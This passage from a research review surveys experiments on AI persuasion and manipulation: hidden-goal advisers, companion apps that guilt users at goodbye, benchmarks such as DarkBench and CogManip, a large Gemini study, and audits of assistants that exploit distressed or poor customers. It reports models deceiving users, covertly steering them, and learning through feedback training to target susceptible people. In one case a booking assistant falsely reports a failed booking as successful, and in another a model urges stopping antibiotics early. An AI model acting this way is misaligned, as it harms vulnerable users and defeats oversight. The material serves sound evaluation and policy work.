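These differences are much larger than those from profiles, but the experiment was tiny. The average extra movement was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 1.07. The researchers also switched the instructions and the signals on and off together. With both on, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more statements, so a more assertive style may explain part of the effect, whether or not the model inferred people's feelings correctly.

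Telling people about the sensing may not protect them much, because they may recognise an attempt to influence them and still respond to it. After the researchers disclosed the sensing, participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but there was no clear evidence that the signals moved their opinions any less. Disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity could also have lowered the ratings. Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the advertisements and tailored them to personality, and this made no detectable difference to the effect of matching.

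### Personalisation over several days

Most experiments on persuasion last a few minutes, whereas people may use the same assistant for years. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day on five days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long personal questionnaire, and a third had neither.

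Participants felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and came to see it as more competent and useful, but personalisation did not affect any of this. It also didn't make them more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice. The version with a memory had nothing stored at that point, so the instruction to personalise may have caused this. The gap narrowed over the week.

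Memory had two effects that could matter to a manipulator. People told the chatbot with a memory slightly more about themselves as the days went on, and accepted more of its plausible suggestions in the over-reliance test. Both results come from exploratory analyses that the researchers did not correct for the number of outcomes tested, so they need confirming. If they hold up, an assistant that remembers people will gradually learn more about them, even if this knowledge gives it no advantage at first.

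### Advisers with a hidden aim

In the political experiments, the chatbot argued for a position and participants could judge its case. When a chatbot hides its aim, people lack some of the information they need to do that. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) assigned 233 people to one of three AI assistants for help with financial decisions, such as purchases, and emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict. The neutral assistant tried to serve the user. The manipulative one covertly tried to steer the user towards a particular option that was not the best. The third had the same hidden aim and could also choose from a set of established psychological tactics during the conversation.

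In the financial decisions, the odds that people rated the hidden option above the best one were 5.24 times as high with the manipulative assistant as with the neutral one, and 7.96 times as high when the manipulative assistant also had the tactics. In the emotional decisions, the odds were 5.52 times as high without the tactics and 5.71 times as high with them.

These multiples apply to odds, not probabilities. For example, if 20% of people preferred the inferior option after talking to the neutral assistant, an odds ratio of 5.24 would raise the share to 57%, and 7.96 would raise it to 67%. Either increase would still be very large, although the choices were hypothetical and little was at stake.

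The tactics brought no clear overall advantage, though the study had too few participants to rule out a moderate one. It still shows that a manipulator doesn't need much expertise. An assistant can cause most of the harm just by having the wrong goal, perhaps because people assume that something they have asked for help is trying to help them. Users of a shopping assistant may not realize that it favors a particular outcome, whereas participants in a debate know that the other side wants to win.

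Being good at a decision may not protect people from biased AI advice. A press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026) describes an experiment by Joshua Greubel, Henrik Guhling and Fabian Herweg in which some investments were plainly worse than others. Biased recommendations from an AI could steer people away from the best investment even if they would have chosen it on their own. Herweg concludes that telling customers they are dealing with an AI isn't enough, because what matters is the objective built into it and who profits.

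### Goodbyes on companion apps

A company may need to recognise only one thing about a user to influence them, such as when they are trying to leave a companion app that earns more the longer people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) collected 1,200 replies to goodbyes from six such apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, and identified six manipulative tactics. Some replies implied that the chatbot would suffer if the user abandoned it. Others pressed the user to answer questions or carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

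GPT played the users in these conversations and said goodbye after four replies from the chatbot, so the apps had very little from which to build a profile. The pressure depended on recognising an intention the user had just stated, such as "I think I'll log off now", which is about the easiest inference a language model can make. Better protection of personal data would not prevent this pressure.

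On Noggle's account, this is manipulation even though the user can see it happening, because guilt about hurting a program's feelings is not a good reason to stay. The pressure would probably work best on lonely people, so a company could apply it to everybody and still affect lonely people most, without working out who is lonely.

### Small gains and targeted fraud

An effect too small to matter in one conversation can still be profitable across many if each message costs little. Suppose a fraudster sends 100,000 messages, and 0.2% of recipients pay after a generic message but 0.3% pay after one based on research about them. The research adds 100 victims. If a person did it at $5 per target, it would cost $500,000, or $5,000 for each extra victim. Staab and colleagues estimate that a language model can do such research at a hundredth of the human cost, which would reduce the total to $5,000,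 or $50 for each extra victim. The lower cost can make the fraud profitable even if the messages are no more convincing than those based on a person's research.

Fraudsters also use personal information to make impersonation convincing, which the experiments on political opinion don't measure. Those experiments test whether a profile helps a model choose a better argument. A fraudster who knows the name of someone's manager, or what they bought last week, can use that detail to pose as a person or company the victim trusts. This could work equally well on people of every personality type, so small gains from matching arguments to traits are no reason to expect small gains from targeted fraud.

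Profiles can also help a fraudster or an unscrupulous lender choose whom to approach. Most of the persuasion experiments don't test this use, because they hold the audience fixed and vary the message.

### Correcting false beliefs

Answering what a particular person has said can also help them. Thomas Costello and his colleagues had a language model talk to people who believed a conspiracy theory and respond to the evidence they found convincing. Wei and colleagues cite this work as showing that short conversations can reduce conspiracy beliefs. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) cites another study reporting that personalised AI conversations effectively addressed parents' concerns about vaccination against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer.

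These conversations draw on what people say worries them, which a profile of age or personality does not contain. A general leaflet on vaccine safety may not mention the one side effect that worries a parent, and a chatbot that knew only that the parent was a conscientious 38-year-old would have to ask which it was. The parent also supplies the information knowingly and can see how the chatbot uses it, so this personalisation raises fewer of the objections to secret profiling.

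The finding that facts persuade better than psychological techniques is encouraging for efforts to correct false beliefs, since those efforts can draw on true facts. But training a system only to change minds does not reward accuracy, and in the British experiments, accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. A chatbot that uses unreliable claims to talk someone out of one false belief may leave them with several new ones. Researchers who test such conversations therefore need to check the accuracy of the model's claims as well as how much the person's belief changed.

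## How models are tested for manipulation

Anyone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know both its **propensity** (how often it uses manipulative tactics) and its **efficacy** (how much its influence changes what people believe or do). A model that constantly tries to make users feel guilty has a high propensity, but low efficacy if they ignore it. Most tests measure only one of the two.

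| Kind of test | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts | How often a model uses a tactic when a prompt invites it | Any effect on a person |
| Simulated users | Which tactics a model uses over a whole conversation | Whether real people would react the same way |
| Experiments with people | Whether beliefs and choices change | Serious harm, which it would be unethical to cause |
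| Training experiments | Whether a reward can teach a model to manipulate | Whether commercial training has done so |
| Audits of conversations | Whether a reply exploits what a customer has said | Whether the customer acted on it |

### Scripted prompts

The cheapest method is to send a model a fixed list of prompts and judge the replies. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 660 prompts to look for "dark patterns", design practices that steer users against their own intentions. Its six categories include favouring the developer's own products, posing as the user's friend, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing it. Kran and colleagues tested 14 models and had three of them judge all the replies, including their own. On average, the judges found a dark pattern in 48% of replies, with rates ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for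 GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

Kran and colleagues designed the prompts to bring these patterns out, so the 48% doesn't estimate how often chatbots manipulate people in ordinary use. The figure also combines very different kinds of behaviour. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%, but a model that distorts a text may simply be bad at summarising. Another category covers harmful content such as advice on committing crimes, which is dangerous but doesn't manipulate the person who asked for it. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. DarkBench doesn't test whether a model adapts its tactics to a particular user's weaknesses.

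### Simulated users

Manipulation often takes more than one message, and researchers can cheaply produce thousands of conversations by having a second model play the user. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models this way in 1,000 scenarios, such as a person close to retirement choosing where to put their savings. GPT-4o played the user from a profile that included psychological weaknesses, and the tested model had an objective hidden from the user. After four turns, GPT-4o also scored the conversation out of ten for each of 15 manipulative strategies.

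Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 out of 150 points for manipulation, significantly more than the other nine models. They were also among the five models that scored highest on a public ranking of general ability. The fifth, GPT-5.4, scored lower for manipulation, so a capable model isn't necessarily manipulative. None of the models ever flatly denied a fact. They relied more on flattery and on concealing their goals.

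Instructions made a large difference to DeepSeek-V3.2. When Yue and colleagues told it to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for encouraging dependency and for emotional blackmail fell by 1.41 and 1.03 points. When they told it to secure a particular outcome, such as keeping the conversation going, the scores rose by 0.70 and 0.36. The simulated user's resistance to GPT-5.4 hardly changed under either instruction.

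The simulated users gave in more when models were more manipulative, with a correlation of −0.89 between the manipulation score and the user's resistance. If people behaved like this, a developer could predict a model's efficacy from its propensity alone. But GPT-4o both played the users and judged the conversations. A judge that rates a reply as manipulative may also score the user's agreement as low resistance. And a model playing an anxious character may give in because anxious characters in stories usually do.

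### An experiment with 10,101 people

Google DeepMind measured propensity and efficacy together, using real people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, report nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Each participant gave an opinion on a public policy, a pair of investment funds or a pair of dietary supplements, using a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

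- Some read information cards that favoured one side.
- Some talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions not to deceive anyone or invent information.
- Some talked to Gemini when it had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

The cards are an important control because a few one-sided facts will change some minds without any conversation. The chatbot's added effect is the difference between how many minds it changes and how many the cards change.

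Participants then gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, for example. They could also give up some of a small bonus to support a campaign group, invest in their chosen funds or try their chosen supplement. The researchers had invented all the groups, funds and supplements, and explained this afterwards. The table gives percentages calculated from the study's raw counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who started on the opposite side from the cards or the chatbot.

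| | Information cards | Gemini with a goal only | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides: policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides: investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides: supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Gave up money: policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Gave up money: investments | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Gave up money: supplements | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini influenced people most on investments, the only topic where it reliably changed what they did with their money. On supplements, it changed more minds than the cards only when instructed to manipulate. The supplement cards were written as customer reviews, which may have made them unusually convincing, and participants found Gemini repetitive and less helpful on this topic. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may not predict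 a model's effects in another.

The researchers measured propensity with an automated judge that checked replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. A chatbot with a sales target may therefore manipulate customers even if the business never tells it to. These figures come only from the policy conversations, because the researchers had validated the judge only on that topic.

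The rates rose to 64.5% and 22.3% when simulated users replaced people. Benchmarks with simulated users may therefore greatly overstate how often a model would use such tactics on real people.

### Why more manipulation did not reliably mean more influence

In the policy conversations, telling Gemini to manipulate more than tripled the share of its replies that contained manipulative cues. Yet 49% of people changed sides, compared with 46% without those instructions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Akbulut and colleagues compared the two versions of Gemini on 12 outcomes across the three topics. The version told to manipulate did reliably better on three, all of which concerned what people believed rather than what they did.

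Some tactics may counteract others. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on their sources of information. A total that counts all these cues equally will therefore predict little about whether people change their minds. These correlations don't prove that guilt is ineffective, because Gemini may have used it mostly on people who were already resisting, which would make it look less effective than it is.

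The two versions also had the same goals and could use the same honest arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that facts and evidence persuaded people more than any other strategy they tested, so manipulative cues may add little to a well-informed case. Akbulut and colleagues' measure of efficacy counts every change of mind, whether an honest or a manipulative argument caused it.

Supplements are the main exception. On this topic, the version told to manipulate changed the minds of 55% of people, compared with 41% for the other version. The researchers did not count manipulative cues in these conversations, so they can't say whether the cues were responsible. Participants also rated the version told to manipulate as more knowledgeable (3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.8) and more helpful, so it may have persuaded people by being more useful to talk to.

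*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found a closer link between tactics and effects. People were more susceptible when the manipulative framing was stronger. Appeals to authority and emotion affected behaviour the most, and some effects lasted a week. Emotional appeals appeared powerful in this study but counterproductive in the other, so it is too early to rank tactics by how dangerous they are.

A model that rarely uses manipulative cues may still have considerable influence. In El-Sayed and colleagues' view, manipulation damages people's ability to decide for themselves whatever the outcome, so a high rate of cues matters even if it changes no minds.

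### Whether assistants exploit what customers tell them

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models aim at people's weak points, which Akbulut and colleagues did not study in Gemini. They gave 15 models 540 everyday decisions, each between two options. In one, an airline customer can take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The researchers first asked each model for its recommendation 20 times and kept only the decisions on which it answered consistently. They then made the option the model had not recommended the operator's goal, so that any shift towards it would come from the operator's instructions and not from the model's own view.

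Every customer message contained one sentence about the customer's situation, and each vulnerable customer had a matching control. For example, the control for "Money is extremely tight for me right now" was "Money is not an issue for me right now". The other pairs concerned distress, knowledge of the subject and having someone to talk to. There were two replies for each combination of message and instruction, 619,600 in total. Two language models labelled whether each reply pushed the operator's option and whether it exploited the customer's situation, meaning it used the situation as a reason or as pressure to choose that option.

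A simple count of exploitative replies would be misleading. Models sometimes exploit a customer's situation without any goal, and they can exploit wealth as well as poverty, for instance by telling customers that they can afford an upgrade. Jiang and colleagues therefore used a **difference-in-differences**, which subtracts both effects:

targeting = (rise in exploitation when the model gets a goal, for vulnerable customers) − (the same rise, for control customers)

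The following rates are invented to show the calculation.

| Customer's message | Exploited without a goal | Exploited with a goal | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money is extremely tight | 5% | 25% | 20 points |
| Money is not an issue | 3% | 12% | 9 points |

Targeting here is 20 − 9, or 11 points. Comparing the two groups' rates only when there is a goal would give 13 points, but 2 of those were there before the operator set one. Measuring the increase only among poorer customers would give 20 points, but the rate also rose by 9 points among better-off customers.

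Across the nine open models, an openly stated goal raised the share of replies pushing the operator's option from 13.9% to 54.1%. Targeting was 6.7 points for distress, 10.4 for financial strain, zero for people with nobody to talk to and −3.4 for people who said they knew little. The negative figure means that the models exploited knowledge more than ignorance, perhaps by telling well-informed customers that they didn't need further checks.

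The models exploited different weaknesses depending on the operator's goal. When the operator wanted a faster or more expensive sale, targeting was 14.5 points for distress and 5.7 for financial strain. When the operator wanted customers to skip a protective step, targeting was 1.7 points for distress and 12.7 for financial strain. In one of these cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite encouraged a waiter who was short of money to stop a ten-day course of antibiotics on day four, calling the remaining pills "mostly just an expensive precaution".

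Another version of the instructions offered the model 100 points for each success and told it to consider what the customer "believes, wants and fears". Targeting by the open models rose to 11.6 points for distress and 15.8 for financial strain. They also pushed the goal more often, in 69.3% of replies, but targeting grew faster. This version added the reward and the instruction about fears together, so either could have caused the increase. The result therefore doesn't establish that thinking about a customer's mind leads to more exploitation.

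OpenAI's newer models were the exceptions. GPT-4.1 mini behaved much like the open models, but GPT-5.4 mini was 6.7 points less likely to push the operator's option when a customer was under financial strain than when they weren't. When its operator wanted to sell seat reservations for $120, it advised a customer with little money not to buy one for a 90-minute flight. GPT-6.1 Sol pushed the operator's option in no more than 2.1% of replies under any instruction. By contrast, the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash had targeting effects of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for financial strain. Developers can evidently build a model that refuses to do this, but newer models don't always behave better. The researchers tested no Claude models.

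The customers in this study stated their problems outright, so the models didn't have to infer anything subtle. The study also doesn't show whether anyone would have followed the advice. Every goal conflicted with what the model would have recommended on its own.

Models can also respond badly to vulnerable people when no operator has given them a goal. In *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a simulated user in growing distress asked three commercial models to recommend luxury goods as a source of self-esteem. In some replies, the models agreed that the world judges people by status and then gave detailed help with the purchase they had just discouraged.

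### Whether an outsider can detect exploitation

A regulator or consumer group can usually see a conversation but not the operator's instructions. Jiang and colleagues used replies from the open models to train classifiers that work without those instructions. The best one distinguished exploitative replies from ordinary sales talk with 79% accuracy from the reply alone and 83% when it also had the customer's message, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash judged the replies without special training and were about 62% accurate.

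Real audits would be harder. The researchers left out replies on which their two labelling models disagreed, and those are probably the most ambiguous. Exploitative replies would also make up less than half of real ones. In a more realistic mixture from the open models, 9.1% of replies were exploitative pushes. Out of 1,000 replies from this mixture, one of the better detectors would catch about 61 of the 91 exploitative ones and wrongly flag about 32 others. If fewer operators had such goals, a larger share of the flags would be wrong.

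The detectors also missed more exploitation of vulnerable customers than of the controls, possibly because kindness and exploitation can sound alike. For example, "I know money is tight" may introduce either a cheaper option or a bad deal. Detection was weaker still for kinds of vulnerability missing from the training data, with an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.84 when the training data covered them.

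It is also hard to tell whether a push came from the operator or from the model's own preference. When the operator's instructions stated the goal openly, a classifier could distinguish the two with an AUC of about 0.95. When the instructions told the model to hide the goal, the AUC fell to 0.61 for the open models and 0.53 for the commercial ones, close to guessing. Two people who tried the same task on 50 replies were 56% and 66% accurate. Adding examples of hidden goals to the training data raised the AUC for commercial models to 0.84, but an auditor can't collect examples of every way to hide a goal.

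The exploitation was no harder to detect when the goal was hidden. An auditor could therefore often show that a customer received manipulative advice without being able to show that the company had asked for it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the platforms hosting these assistants could require operators to register their commercial goals, so that auditors would not have to guess them.

### How training can produce targeting

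Targeting can come from training as well as from operators. Developers train models partly on feedback, and a model can learn to please whoever provides it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to the users, the users gave a thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained the model to write more replies like those the users had approved.

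In one setting, users told the chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Some users approved of replies that encouraged them, and the others approved of good advice. The descriptions of the first group implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while still giving everyone else good advice.

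Invented approval rates show why training would favour this behaviour.

| What the chatbot does | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Approval overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| Encourages everyone | 5% | 90% | 6.7% |
| Encourages only the susceptible 2% | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Encouraging everyone would badly hurt the chatbot's ratings, but encouraging only the susceptible users raises overall approval by 1.4 points. Any cue that separates susceptible users from the rest is therefore useful to the model, and Williams and colleagues found that the effect didn't depend on describing the users as gullible.

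This kind of manipulation is hard to find with ordinary tests. Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with a group of users of whom 2% were susceptible. A tester who samples typical conversations will mostly see good advice.

Adding safety examples, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although it could improve benchmark scores. In another setting, a booking assistant learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter out problematic conversations before training, the assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking.

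All the users were simulated, and other language models wrote their personalities. Real people may reveal their susceptibility less clearly, and few of them may reward harmful encouragement. The experiment therefore shows that feedback training can produce targeting, but not that it has done so in any commercial chatbot. The behaviour isn't limited to Llama, since it also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but both model families are from 2024.

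### Whether models persuade by reading minds

A model that persuades people by working out what they believe and want should become more persuasive as its inferences improve. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability with a game called MindGames. A persuader reveals facts about three proposals to get a target to choose a particular one. The target lacks four facts. It will choose the persuader's proposal if it learns a certain two of them, but a different proposal if it learns all four. The persuader must therefore find out what the target knows and values before deciding what to reveal.

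The target was a simple program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and was unaffected by rhetoric. Human persuaders succeeded in 29% of games, while revealing facts at random would succeed in less than 10%. OpenAI's o1-preview did not reliably beat 10%. When the researchers gave the persuaders a description of the target's knowledge and values, o1-preview succeeded in 78% of games and humans in 22%.

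Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the later model o3 in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. The model succeeded in 6% of games without the description and 65% with it. It could use information about the target but was poor at collecting it. It asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts.

The researchers then replaced the program with people, who played a role with assigned values in one experiment and used their own values in another. Although o3 had failed to find out what the program believed, it persuaded people more often than human persuaders did, and the difference was significant when it had the description. Moore and colleagues conclude that persuaders can succeed through rhetoric and other means that don't require understanding the other person's mind.

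The first result may partly reflect the artificial target, since the program gave persuaders none of the hints that people drop in conversation. The role-playing experiment was also small, with 184 usable games. The researchers excluded 182 of the 413 games because the target's first choice didn't fit the values they were assigned. o3 dates from April 2025, and newer models may be better at asking the right questions. If so, MindGames could help show whether that makes them more persuasive.

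### How developers and regulators use the tests

Google DeepMind uses its experiments to check models against a threshold for harmful manipulation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes this threshold as an "exploratory" critical capability level in the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It covers models that somebody could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company tested Gemini 3 Pro for this capability and has released the materials so others can run the same studies.

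An ethical experiment can't cause severe harm, so DeepMind has to judge from small shifts in opinion or bonuses of a few dollars what a model could do when the stakes are much higher. The threshold is also a poor guide to everyday commercial manipulation. A shop's AI assistant that pushes anxious customers into unsuitable purchases could do a lot of damage in total, even if the model is far below the threshold for severe harm.

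In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks with capability thresholds. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. This approach focuses more on how a model behaves and who uses it than on how persuasive it could be. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that behaviour can improve greatly, but they don't show whether the policy caused the improvement.

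In a 2024 study of efficacy, Anthropic measured how much people's agreement with a claim changed after they read an argument for it. Claude 3 Opus wrote arguments about as persuasive as those written by people. The study used single written arguments, so it doesn't show how a model would behave in a long conversation with a vulnerable person.

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess in their most advanced models, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both the Act and the Code focus on harmful outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues argue that tests before release should also cover manipulative tactics, because developers can observe how a model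 behaves before anyone has come to harm.

A developer's tests may also miss what happens after an operator adds its own instructions. Jiang and colleagues found that a single sentence stating the operator's goal was enough to produce targeting in 12 of the 15 models tested. They recommend that developers include operator goals in their safety evaluations.

### Whether better inference causes more harm

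These tests rarely measure whether a model that makes better inferences about people also harms them more. Jiang and colleagues varied the information the model had about the customer, but did not measure what customers did. Akbulut and colleagues measured what people did, but left for future research what happens when a model has information about their weaknesses. Williams and colleagues showed a model learning to single out susceptible users, but those users were simulated. MindGames varies how much information the persuader has about the target, but persuading someone to choose a different proposal isn't the same as harming them.

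A direct test would give the same model the same hidden goal in every conversation and vary only what it is told about the person. The model would receive no information in some conversations, an accurate description of the person's vulnerability in others, and somebody else's description in the rest. Researchers would then measure how much worse off people were after following the model's advice. The wrong descriptions are necessary because accurate personalisation can be more persuasive than inaccurate personalisation without being more persuasive than a generic message, as Hackenburg and Margetts found with political messages.

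Such a test would need many participants. Suppose that 40% of people choose the worse option when the model knows nothing about them, and 45% do when it has an accurate description of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 1,530 people in each group. The experiment on assistants with a hidden aim had 233 people across all groups, enough to detect the large effect of the aim itself but not an effect of this size.

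Ethics also limits these tests. The people who matter most are those in real distress or financial trouble, and researchers can't knowingly lead them into bad loans. Researchers could use small stakes and explain the deception afterwards, as Akbulut and colleagues did, or study the records of companies whose assistants already know about their customers' circumstances. Records would show what happened to real customers, but those identified as vulnerable differ from others in many ways, so it would be hard to tell how much of any harm came from the inference.
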